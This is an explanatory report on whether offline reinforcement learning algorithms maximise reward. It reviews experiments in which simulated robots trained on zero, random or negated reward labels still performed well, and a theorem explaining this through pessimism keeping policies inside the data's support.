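# Do offline reinforcement learning algorithms maximise cumulative reward?

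## What offline reinforcement learning is meant to maximise

Offline reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, with the stated aim of collecting as much reward as possible. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, however, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several of these algorithms on data with the sign of every reward flipped, and on many datasets the resulting policies still did the task well.

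### The objective and the data

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step there is a state s (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and an action a (the forces its motors apply). The environment then moves to a new state s′, and a reward r(s, a), which is just a number, grades the step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, the record of its states and actions is a trajectory, and the return is the total reward along it. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a steady reward of 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. The objective, in the standard form given by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is the expected return:

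J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation averages over starting states, over the policy's own random choices and over chance in the environment.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. A second value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The two are related by Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], which is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. An agent that knew Q for the best policy could maximise expected return by choosing the action with the highest Q in every state.

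Ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning alternates between acting and learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a static dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), and nobody runs the policy until training is over. This suits medicine or driving, where a half-trained policy could hurt someone. Levine and colleagues state that the goal is still for the policy to attain the largest possible cumulative reward once it acts in the real environment.

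The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that generated the dataset. The data support is the set of state-action pairs that the dataset's distribution covers. The dataset contains no evidence about what an action leads to outside this support.

The rewards in an offline dataset are a column of numbers, so these data rewards can differ from the true reward, which defines the task and is used to score the finished policy. The two are the same in a textbook, but an experimenter can overwrite the data rewards without changing the task. In this report, "wrong reward labels" means data rewards that have been replaced by zero, by random numbers, or by the negative of the true reward.

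The simplest way to use such a dataset is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning that ignores the rewards and copies the recorded action in each recorded state. Its mistakes can compound, which Levine and colleagues illustrate with a bound. Suppose every recorded action is optimal and the copy errs in a fraction ε of states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on the number of mistakes still grows as H²ε, because one mistake can carry the policy into states unlike any it trained on, where the error rate ε no longer applies and more mistakes follow. If the learner could collect correct labels in the states it visits itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, leaving aside a constant in both bounds, the first is 1,000 mistakes, which guarantees nothing, and the second is 1.

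To compare results across tasks, researchers mostly use the normalised score from *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though in a few domains the expert is a hand-designed controller. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with a return of about 5,927 scores 50. The score is calculated from undiscounted return and, in the wrong-label experiments, from the true reward, whichever reward the algorithm trained on.

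### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning estimates the Q of the best policy by repeatedly moving each estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest current estimate. The formula does not depend on which policy collected the data, so in principle the method could run on any dataset. A two-state example shows what goes wrong.

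Suppose a robot starts in state A, where it can only step forward into state B, for a reward of 1. In B it can step again (reward 1), stop (reward 0), or leap, which makes it fall (reward −3). Each action in B ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The dataset contains many visits to B, in which the behaviour policy stepped 30% of the time, stopped 70% of the time, and never leapt. Training starts from arbitrary value estimates, and the one for leaping is 5.

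Training soon produces correct values for the recorded actions, with Q(B, step) = 1 and Q(B, stop) = 0. The estimate for leaping stays at 5 because no transition in the data updates it. The maximum value in B is therefore 5, and this error carries over to A, where Q(A, step) settles at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, although the best achievable value is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The finished policy leaps in B and gets an actual return of 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7, well below the behaviour policy's average of 1.27.

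An online learner with the same bad estimate would leap, fall, and revise the estimate downwards. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by making more passes over the same data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a general version of this for problems small enough to store Q in a table. They show that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different problem, in which every untried action leads straight to an end state and gives a reward equal to the action's initial estimate. The leaping policy is optimal for that problem rather than the intended one.

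Updating a neural network's value estimates for recorded actions also changes its estimates for similar actions that were never tried. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select ones that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and the network independently overestimates or underestimates each by 1 with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the highest estimate is too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

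Fujimoto and colleagues measured the harm on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to choose actions with high estimated Q. In one experiment, two learners trained simultaneously with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did worse in every trial. In another experiment, the learner received a million transitions from an expert. It soon began to favour actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where the existing algorithms in its tests scored below the policy that collected the data.

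### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means giving low estimated value to actions whose consequences the data do not show. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, introduce the idea with a problem that has only one state and several actions ("arms"), each with an unknown average reward. Picking the arm with the best average in the data can be a mistake if that average comes from a few lucky samples. For example, one arm might have averaged 0.7 over 1,000 tries and another 1.0 over two tries. The pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each average and picks the arm with the highest lower bound. With a margin of 1/√n for n tries, the lower bounds are about 0.67 and 0.29, so the rule picks the first arm.

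Choosing the arm with the highest lower bound limits the possible loss. Write R for an arm's true average and R⁻ for its lower bound, and let a* be the truly best arm and â the chosen arm. If the bounds hold, R(â) is at least R⁻(â), which is at least R⁻(a*) because â has the highest lower bound. The loss R(a*) − R(â) is therefore at most R(a*) − R⁻(a*), the amount by which the bound underestimates the best arm. Uncertainty about the other arms, however large, does not increase this limit. The guarantee for choosing by raw averages depends on the worst estimate among all the arms. Jiang and Xie extend the argument to problems with many steps, where the data need to cover one good policy well rather than every policy the algorithm might consider.

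In those longer problems, the simplest form of pessimism lowers the value estimates. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, writes the adjusted estimate as Q(s, a) − λU(s, a), where U measures uncertainty and, in the tabular case, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data. The leaping robot's data contain no leaps, so a large enough penalty lowers the value of leaping below that of stepping, and the policy chooses to step. Other algorithms get a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, discarding rarely recorded actions, or planning against the worst value function that still fits the data.

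All of these corrections are meant to improve return. They also make training depend on something other than the reward, because the count used to compute U depends on which actions the behaviour policy took and would be the same whatever the reward labels were.

### Three questions inside one

"Does it maximise reward?" runs together at least three questions, and an algorithm can get a different answer on each.

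One version of the question is whether the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, includes the recorded rewards. It does in conservative Q-learning, a leading pessimistic algorithm, whose loss Che gives as a sum of two terms. The first fits the value estimates to targets built from the recorded rewards, and the second pushes value estimates down without using any reward.

A high return does not establish that the reward produced it. In Fujimoto and colleagues' test on expert data, behaviour cloning obtained the best results of any method, although it does not use rewards. Finding out what a learned policy responds to requires changing the rewards or the data, training again, and seeing how the policy changes. The effective objective is the objective that best predicts those changes in the policy. It describes an algorithm together with a dataset, so one algorithm may have different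 effective objectives on different datasets.

The last question is whether a trained network has an internal goal and, if so, what it is. A policy as defined above takes a state as input and outputs action probabilities, without receiving the reward. Its weights might still encode something that works as a goal, which may or may not involve reward. Retraining experiments provide only indirect evidence about this, because two networks could behave the same way in every test and still differ internally.

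### Three hypotheses about the effective objective

Under plain return maximisation, the textbook reading, the learned policy comes close to the highest expected return that any policy could obtain, including policies whose actions the data do not cover. Return is measured in the data reward.

Plain imitation is the hypothesis that the learned policy reproduces the behaviour policy. If this is true, the rewards don't affect the policy, which scores about as well as behaviour cloning whatever the reward labels are.

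Return maximisation restricted to the data support is the view that the policy obtains the highest data-reward return of any policy that stays inside the support. Fujimoto and colleagues prove an early form of this for deterministic problems with a table of values and data recorded as trajectories. They show that a version of Q-learning that only considers recorded actions converges to the best policy whose transitions are all in the dataset. Li and colleagues state the general version as a constrained problem, using a function c(s, a) that equals 1 for state-action pairs outside the support and 0 for pairs inside it. The policy maximises its expected return in the data reward, subject to the expected total of c being at most zero.

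The example of the robot in state B distinguishes between the three hypotheses. Negating the labels makes stepping worth −1, leaves stopping at 0, and would make a leap worth +3 if the data contained one.

| Hypothesis | True rewards | Negated rewards | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return maximisation | Step | Leap | No preference |
| Plain imitation | Step 30%, stop 70% | Step 30%, stop 70% | Step 30%, stop 70% |
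| Return maximisation within the support | Step | Stop | Step or stop, with no preference between them |

With the true rewards, plain and support-restricted maximisation lead to the same action here. An ordinary benchmark run, which trains and scores on the true reward, could not distinguish them in a case like this, but a run with negated reward labels could.

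## Experiments that train on wrong rewards

Two research groups independently ran tests of this kind and published them in 2023. Li and colleagues write that they learned of the other paper only after submitting their own. Both groups tested algorithms from 2018 to 2022, so the results apply to that generation of methods.

### Zero and average rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, developed a method that learns a reward function from human preferences. A person compares two short clips from an existing dataset, a neural network fits a reward function to the answers, and an offline algorithm trains on the dataset with the network's rewards filled in. To evaluate the method, they needed tasks on which a bad reward function leads to a bad policy, so they tried two reward functions that ignore the task. One gave every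 recorded step a reward of zero, and the other gave every step the dataset's average reward.

They ran four algorithms on 17 D4RL tasks. Their main results come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. The table shows returns measured with the true reward, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy and "expert" data from a fully trained one.

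| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |

Deleting all the reward information lowered the return by about 5% on halfcheetah-medium. On hopper-medium, replacing every reward with zero lowered the return by 16%, while replacing every reward with the average did not lower it.

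Plain imitation can account for most of these results, which are hard to explain by return maximisation alone. Shin and colleagues show that when every reward is zero, AWR gives all actions equal weight and becomes behaviour cloning. The zero column is therefore a cloning baseline, and training on the true rewards improved on it only modestly. The average column is a less clean test on hopper because episodes there end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward gives longer episodes a higher return.

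The expert rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because AWR did far worse on expert data than on medium data even with the true reward. A return of 467.8 on HalfCheetah is a normalised score of about 6, so the last row compares three policies that all failed. Shin and colleagues get a more informative result from BEAR, an algorithm that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. On halfcheetah-expert, BEAR's returns were 11,329 with true rewards, 11,269 with average rewards and 10,628 with zero rewards, or normalised scores of roughly 94, 93 and 88.

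The "random" column in the published tables almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, not the result of training on random rewards. Its value is 18.3 for every hopper dataset and −285.8 for every halfcheetah dataset, whichever algorithm the table covers, and training runs on different data would not match like that. The halfcheetah value is also close to D4RL's reference value of −280 for a random policy. Li and colleagues describe the earlier study as having found good learning from random rewards, but these tables don't support this. The study tested zero and constant reward labels, but not random or negated ones.

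### Random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with about 16,000 trained agents. They used 15 D4RL datasets, covering three simulated robots (hopper, halfcheetah and the two-legged walker2d), and 15 datasets from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on the true rewards, zero rewards, negated rewards, and random rewards drawn between 0 and 1 for each step. The five algorithms were conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), the decision transformer (which predicts actions from a target return), ATAC and PSPI. The last two have proven pessimism guarantees. ATAC trains its policy against deliberately unfavourable value estimates that still roughly fit the data. Each reported D4RL score averages ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

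The best-known result is for ATAC on the hopper-medium dataset. ATAC's normalised score was 84.8 when trained on the true rewards, 94.0 when they were replaced with zeros, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 when they were negated. The behaviour policy scored 44.3 and behaviour cloning scored 53.3.

The negated run is the hardest of these to reconcile with plain return maximisation. Hopper's true reward gives 1 for each step the robot stays up, adds its forward speed, and subtracts a small penalty for motor effort. With the sign flipped, staying up and moving forward both reduce the robot's reward. A policy that maximised this return would fall over immediately or hop backwards, and would score badly on the true reward. ATAC's policy instead hopped forward and stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps.

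The other two labels provide less direct evidence. When every reward is zero, all policies earn the same total, so plain maximisation neither explains the score of 94.0 nor is contradicted by it. Random labels between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so in an environment where a fall ends the episode, a robot collects more reward by staying up longer, although Li and colleagues say that none of the wrong rewards encourages it to stay alive. Random labels give the robot no reason to move forward, so the score of 92.3 still needs explaining.

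Plain imitation also fails to explain the results on the same dataset. Copying the average behaviour in the data would explain why the scores are similar across the wrong reward labels, but not why they are around 40 points above cloning and about twice the behaviour policy's score.

The large gap between cloning and both ATAC and PSPI, a close relative of ATAC, is a more reliable finding than any advantage of wrong rewards over true ones. PSPI scored 94.5 on hopper-medium with the true reward and between 88 and 93 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues also removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker2d data in the runs with wrong rewards, although ATAC did about as well on hopper-medium when they made the same change with the true rewards.

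Hopper-medium is also an unusually striking case. The next table shows ATAC's normalised scores on the medium and expert data for all three robots.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
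| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On walker2d-medium, training on the wrong labels improved on cloning by between a quarter and a half as much as training on the true reward did. On halfcheetah-medium, the wrong labels gave almost no improvement, and ATAC trained on them did about as well as cloning. Apart from those on hopper-medium, most of the results in the table are consistent with imitation plus a modest benefit from the true reward.

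The results on expert datasets are strong evidence against plain return maximisation, because a policy trained on negated rewards still performed at expert level. They are consistent with imitation, since behaviour cloning does just as well on those datasets. The result also depends on the algorithm, as IQL and CQL lost much of their score on hopper-expert when the reward labels were wrong.

### Robot-arm tasks

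In the Meta-World experiments, the arm has to complete tasks such as pushing an object to a target or inserting a peg. Li and colleagues generated 110 trajectories for each task, 10 from a hand-written controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They tested the trained policies on 50 goals that did not appear in the data. They also changed the environment so that success ends the episode and the true reward is between −1 and 0 at every step.

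That second change makes the negated and random labels favour failure. Both are zero or positive at every step, so an arm that never finishes the task keeps collecting reward for up to 500 steps, while one that succeeds early stops collecting it. An algorithm that only maximised return would therefore avoid finishing. ATAC's success rates on four of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
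|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peg-insert-side | 58% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| reach | 59% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| push | 19% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 27% |
| drawer-open | 88% | 72% | 35% | 41% | 69% |

On the first two tasks, training on the wrong labels worked about as well as training on the true reward, and much better than cloning. On push, it still beat cloning, but by less when the labels were misleading. On drawer-open, ATAC did worse than cloning whichever reward it was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that this could come from overfitting or from the difficulty of optimising over long episodes.

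Averaged over all 15 tasks, the published rates for ATAC are 73% with true rewards, 72% with zeros and 71% with negated rewards, compared with 71% for cloning. Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Overall, true rewards gave ATAC hardly any advantage on these datasets, so it was fairly easy to succeed with wrong labels.

Li and colleagues also tested 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which some steps carry a safety cost. They kept the rewards, deleted every recorded step with a non-zero cost, and trained ATAC and PSPI without giving them any safety information. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset did so on 7. The comparison used only three seeds, and it tests whether an algorithm stays near its data rather than whether it ignores reward labels.

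### How the researchers chose the settings

The main design weakness of the wrong-reward experiments is how Li and colleagues set the degree of pessimism. Every algorithm except the decision transformer has one or two settings that affect it. For each dataset and each kind of label, they tried up to four combinations of these settings, with two seeds on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They scored the resulting policies on the true reward and kept the best combination. A "zero reward" run therefore had no true rewards in its training data, but they still used the true reward to choose which version of the algorithm to report, which someone with no reward information could not have done.

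ATAC's β setting controls how strongly its value estimates must agree with the recorded rewards and transitions. A low β gives the reward labels less influence and makes the algorithm more pessimistic. β was selected from 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. On hopper-medium, the selected value was 10 for the true reward, 100 for zero and random labels, and 1 for negated labels. Across the 15 D4RL datasets, the lowest value was selected 11 times for negated labels and 4 times for true ones. This is what one would expect if testing on the true reward had reduced the influence of misleading labels.

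Choosing β from four options can't by itself explain the hopper-medium result, because that choice carries at most two bits of information, far too little to specify how a one-legged robot should hop. The training updates in the wrong-label runs never used the true reward. So for at least one value of β, the data and the algorithm were enough to produce a fast, stable gait from negated rewards.

Selecting the best-scoring setting could make a result that holds for one setting look like a general property of the algorithm. Li and colleagues list the best-scoring settings but not the scores of the others, so it is unclear how badly ATAC would have done with a different β. The comparison with cloning is also slightly uneven, because cloning has no pessimism setting to tune.

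The final results use ten new seeds to remove a separate bias, which comes from picking the best of several noisy scores. The best score is usually inflated by luck and tends to fall when researchers repeat the run. PSPI on the hopper-medium-expert data with random labels averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 on the new seeds, and the paper reports the lower number. But the researchers still chose the settings using the true reward.

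Some algorithms were insensitive to the reward labels even without being tuned on the true reward. Li and colleagues did not tune the decision transformer, and on hopper-medium it scored 62.4 with the true reward and between 62.6 and 63.5 with the wrong ones, about ten points above cloning. Shin and colleagues describe a fixed training length for each kind of environment and no tuning by label. The evidence for the 40-point improvement over cloning is weaker, because it comes only from tuned algorithms. An experiment that fixed β in advance, or chose it using only the rewards in the data, would show how much of that improvement remains.

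### Wrong rewards as a control

If an algorithm scores nearly as well on a benchmark with its rewards deleted, the score is a poor measure of how well it uses rewards. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to distinguish performance due to maximising return from performance due to the data and the algorithm's pessimism.

Shin and colleagues had already used such a control to choose their test tasks. For each task, they measured how far the best score from average rewards, zero rewards or a random policy fell short of the score from true rewards. They divided this shortfall by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst of the three. The result is 2.5% for halfcheetah-medium and zero for hopper-medium. They kept the tasks with at least 20%, which were 5 of the 17.

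Their later results show why the filter matters. They rescaled scores so that the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. On halfcheetah-medium, rewards learned from preferences scored between 94 and 103, but the trivial rewards do about as well on the same scale, with zero rewards at about 95 and average rewards at about 97. On the traffic task flow-merge, which passed the filter, learned rewards scored between 84 and 110, while both trivial rewards come out at around −73. Of these two tasks, a good score is evidence that the learned reward helped only on flow-merge.

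The filter can also keep uninformative tasks. Halfcheetah-random, which contains data from a policy acting at random, barely reached the 20% threshold. AWR's return was 11.0 with the true reward and −48.3 with all rewards set to zero, which are normalised scores of about 2.3 and 1.9. Neither policy could make the cheetah run, so the task is a poor test of a reward function for AWR.

Li and colleagues propose a score for the dataset itself. They want to measure positive data bias, a property of a dataset whereby policies that stay within its support also score well on the true reward. Their estimate uses the lowest true return that an algorithm obtains from zero, random and negated labels:

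estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest wrong-label return)

The estimate is infinite if the denominator is zero or negative. With normalised scores and a best score of 100, the estimate for ATAC is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, on hopper-medium and 100 / (100 − 41.4), or about 1.7, on halfcheetah-medium. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. The tuning problem also affects it, because choosing better settings raises the lowest score.

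The control has influenced later work. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) cite both studies as their reason for moving away from D4RL. Their method also learns rewards from human comparisons, but it arranges the clips in a ranked list so that each comparison provides more information. They tested it on new datasets they built from Meta-World and another collection of simulated control tasks. Most of their tests use the stored experience of an online learner, including its early mistakes and later successes.

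Choi and colleagues apply the 2023 finding rather than repeat it with newer algorithms, because they train their policies with IQL, one of the five algorithms that Li and colleagues had tested. Li and colleagues did not test model-based algorithms, which learn a simulator of the environment from the data, or tasks with camera images as input, and they name both as open cases.

With the new datasets, policies do depend on the quality of the reward in several tasks. On box-close, where the arm has to put a lid on a box, Choi and colleagues report a success rate of 93% with the true reward, 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons, and 52% with their own method. On drawer-open, the standard model reached 98% and the true reward 100%, so we still can't use that task to distinguish a mediocre reward model from a perfect one.

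Li and colleagues had also trained IQL on box-close, using data from their noisy hand-written controller. IQL's success rate was 58% with true rewards and 54% with all rewards set to zero. The two experiments differ in several ways, and an imperfect learned reward is not the same as a zero reward. Still, IQL's performance on box-close barely changed when the rewards were removed from one dataset, but depended heavily on reward quality with the other.

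## How pessimism keeps a policy inside its data

Li and colleagues use a theorem about algorithms and a property of datasets to explain why training with wrong reward labels can still produce a good policy. According to the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that stays inside the data support, whatever the reward labels are. Whether that policy also does the task well depends on the dataset property, which they call positive data bias.

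### The constrained problem

The theorem compares the learned policy with the solution to the constrained problem behind support-restricted return maximisation. With r̃ for the data reward, and c(s, a) again equal to 1 outside the support and 0 inside it, the problem is:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0

Since c is never negative, a policy satisfies the constraint only if it has no chance of ever leaving the support. Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem even though it doesn't explicitly include the constraint. They call the resulting incentive to stay inside the support the "survival instinct". This metaphor describes which policies get the highest pessimistic value estimates, and doesn't imply that the policy has any drive to survive.

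The labels still matter under this theorem, because the learned policy's return in r̃ is close to the highest of any policy that stays inside the support. With negated labels, the supported policy with the highest return in r̃ is the one with the lowest true return. If the theorem describes the hopper-medium run, ATAC was optimising for the worst hopping that the data allowed, and the resulting policy still scored 91.5.

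Staying inside the support also differs from imitation, because the constraint applies to state-action pairs, not whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie explain that methods based on value functions need data on the states and actions a policy visits, but not on its complete trajectories. A policy can therefore follow the start of one recorded trajectory and the end of another if both pass through the same state, and the result may be better than any single recorded trajectory.

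### Why copying recorded actions is not enough

The constraint covers all of the policy's future actions, so an action within the support can still violate it by leading to a state for which the data contain no actions. This happens with the last action of a recording that stops early, for example because a supervisor stepped in or time ran out. Anything the policy does in the state that follows is outside the support.

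Behaviour cloning copies these dead-end actions about as often as they appear. If they made up 1% of the recorded actions in every state, a perfect clone would have a 63% chance of leaving the support within 100 steps. To satisfy the constraint, a policy must avoid them completely, which requires information about where each action leads.

Value estimates can provide this information. A low value for the dead-end state lowers the value of the action that leads there, then the value of the action before that, and so on back through the recording. Overestimates spread the same way in ordinary Q-learning. In the earlier example, the inflated value of leaping in state B raised the value of stepping in state A.

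Li and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a small grid world, where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Of 500 recorded episodes, 400 ended in the lava and 100 reached the key. Cloning, which chose the most common action in each state, went into the lava. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that stores its values in a table, reached the key whether its reward labels were zero, random or negated.

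The hopper-medium-replay dataset, which mixes data from many stages of training, provides similar evidence on a larger task. The robot stayed up for an average of 197 steps in the dataset and 345 steps under a policy cloned from it. PSPI kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps when trained with every reward set to zero, and did the same when trained with the rewards negated.

Whether a policy leaves the data's support depends on how the dataset marks the end of an episode. The algorithm assumes that nothing follows a terminal transition, so a recorded fall works like a state in which the robot can remain forever without leaving the support. A policy could then satisfy the constraint by falling over, which is why Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls in their wrong-label runs.

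### From pessimism to the constraint

A standard way to handle a constraint is to penalise violations. Here, the penalty gives the Lagrangian reward r̃ − λc, which equals r̃ inside the support and r̃ − λ outside it. If λ is high enough, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian reward will hardly ever leave the support.

Because c is zero for every recorded pair, labelling the dataset with the Lagrangian reward r̃ − λc would give the same numbers as labelling it with r̃. An algorithm that does well under every reward function consistent with the labels must therefore do well under the Lagrangian reward too, even though no one gives it that reward.

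Li and colleagues call this property admissibility. Write J with a subscript for the expected return measured in a particular reward, and π̂ for the learned policy. An algorithm is R-admissible if, with high probability, the following holds for every comparison policy π:

max over r̄ of [ J_r̄(π) − J_r̄(π̂) ] ≤ error(π)

The maximum is over all reward functions r̄ that agree with r̃ on the support and take any values between −R and 1 outside it. The difference in brackets is the regret, or how much better the comparison policy does. The error on the right shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided the data cover π. A larger R means a more pessimistic algorithm, because the policy has to do well even if the rewards outside the data are very bad.

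The constraint follows in a few lines, given here in a slightly simplified form. Let π† be the best policy that stays inside the support, C(π̂) the expected discounted number of steps that the learned policy spends outside it, and e the error for π†. Choose a price λ of at most R − 1, so that the Lagrangian reward is one of the functions r̄. Since π† never leaves, it never pays the price, and admissibility gives:

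J_r̃(π†) − [ J_r̃(π̂) − λC(π̂) ] ≤ e

The term λC(π̂) can't be negative, so the learned policy's return in the data reward is at most e below that of the best supported policy. Rearranging the same inequality limits the time spent outside:

C(π̂) ≤ [ J_r̃(π̂) − J_r̃(π†) + e ] / λ

With rewards between −1 and 1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9. If e is negligible, a penalty coefficient of 2,000 limits C(π̂) to 0.01. Li and colleagues' own proof replaces 2/(1 − γ) with a finer measure of how much return a policy can gain by breaking the constraint slightly.

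### Which algorithms the proof covers

Li and colleagues show that nine algorithms are admissible when their settings make them pessimistic enough:

- ATAC, PSPI, ARMOR and CPPO train the policy against an unfavourable value function or model of the environment that still fits the data.
- VI-LCB and MOPO subtract a penalty where the data are thin.
- PPI, PQI and MOReL rule out or heavily penalise actions with too little data.

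The proofs assume a finite table of states and actions, whereas the experiments used neural networks. Some of the proofs are for modified versions of the algorithms. For example, the original MOReL and MOPO take the reward function as given, but the versions in the proofs learn it from the labels. Li and colleagues only sketch the proof for MOPO.

IQL, CQL and the decision transformer are not among the nine, so the theorem covers only two of the five algorithms in the wrong-reward experiments. Li and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that IQL is similar in spirit to PPI and PQI. But the uncovered algorithms were less consistent at keeping the robot up. With every reward in hopper-expert labelled zero, ATAC and PSPI kept it up for more than 990 steps on average, compared with 608 for IQL and 19 for CQL. The decision transformer kept it up for 966 steps, but any good imitator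 of that dataset would do about as well, since behaviour cloning reached 998.

### How bad the unknown has to look

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much pessimism the constraint requires. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy can stay inside the data forever for a reward of −1 per step, a discounted total of −10. The data also contain an exit step with a reward of +1, but the recordings stop there. Leaving is worth 1 + 0.9V, where V is the value the algorithm assigns to the next state. The policy stays only if this is less than −10, so V must be below about −12.2.

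If all rewards are between −1 and 1, the worst possible future is −1 per step forever, a discounted total of −10. With V = −10, leaving is worth −8 and the policy leaves. So an algorithm that assumes the true worst case about the unknown is not pessimistic enough to satisfy the constraint.

The settings Li and colleagues list for ATAC and PSPI allow much lower values. The floor on their target values is 2/(1 − γ) times the lowest reward label or −1, whichever is lower. In this example the floor is −20. If the trained estimates reach it, leaving is worth −17 and the policy stays, but the floor doesn't guarantee that they will. In the grid world, Li and colleagues likewise set the value of unseen states below the lowest return the labels could produce.

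The next table varies the reward for staying and keeps the exit reward at +1.

| Reward per step inside the data | Value of staying | Choice if V = −10 (leaving is worth −8) | Choice if V = −20 (leaving is worth −17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Stay | Stay |
| 0 | 0 | Stay | Stay |
| −0.5 | −5 | Stay | Stay |
| −1 | −10 | Leave | Stay |

### Is this just worst-case reward maximisation?

A pessimistic algorithm can still be seen as maximising reward, but for the worst environment consistent with the data. CPPO does this explicitly. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across all models of the environment that fit the data well enough. ATAC and ARMOR do something similar, but measure the policy's return relative to that of a reference policy.

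The reply works well for the first three rows of the table. If staying gives a reward of 0 per step and leaving the data might give −1 per step, a cautious reward maximiser has a reason to stay. The good results with zero labels are therefore compatible with worst-case reward maximisation, as long as the algorithm allows for negative rewards outside the data. If it assumed rewards were never negative, it would have no reason to prefer staying.

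Worst-case maximisation and the support constraint lead to different actions in the last row, where staying already gives the lowest reward the task allows. No unknown outcome can be worse, so a maximiser with correct beliefs about the range of rewards takes the +1 and leaves. The support constraint still requires the policy to stay. Negated labels move an algorithm towards this situation, because they give the lowest rewards to the behaviour that the task rewards most.

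The worst-case description can still fit the last row if the set of possible environments includes some that give rewards far below −1 per step. In CPPO, the range of rewards is a setting, and the admissibility proof requires a wide range. The algorithm then maximises return in an environment that the task's reward limits rule out. The low rewards that keep the policy inside its data come from that setting, not from the reward labels, so the constrained problem is a more informative description of the effective objective than "reward maximisation".

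In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's return by 10 and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. But if V, the assumed value of the unknown, stays fixed at −10 in the example, staying is now worth 0 and leaving is worth 2 − 9 = −7. The policy switches from leaving to staying because the reward labels have risen relative to V.

### What the theorem assumes

The data must cover an optimal policy for the true task, meaning they include every state-action pair that this policy visits. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe this as arguably the weakest coverage assumption that allows accurate learning of the optimal value. Stronger assumptions require data on everything that any policy could reach. Li and colleagues also assume that the data cover the solution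 to the constrained problem, which may be a different policy when the labels are wrong.
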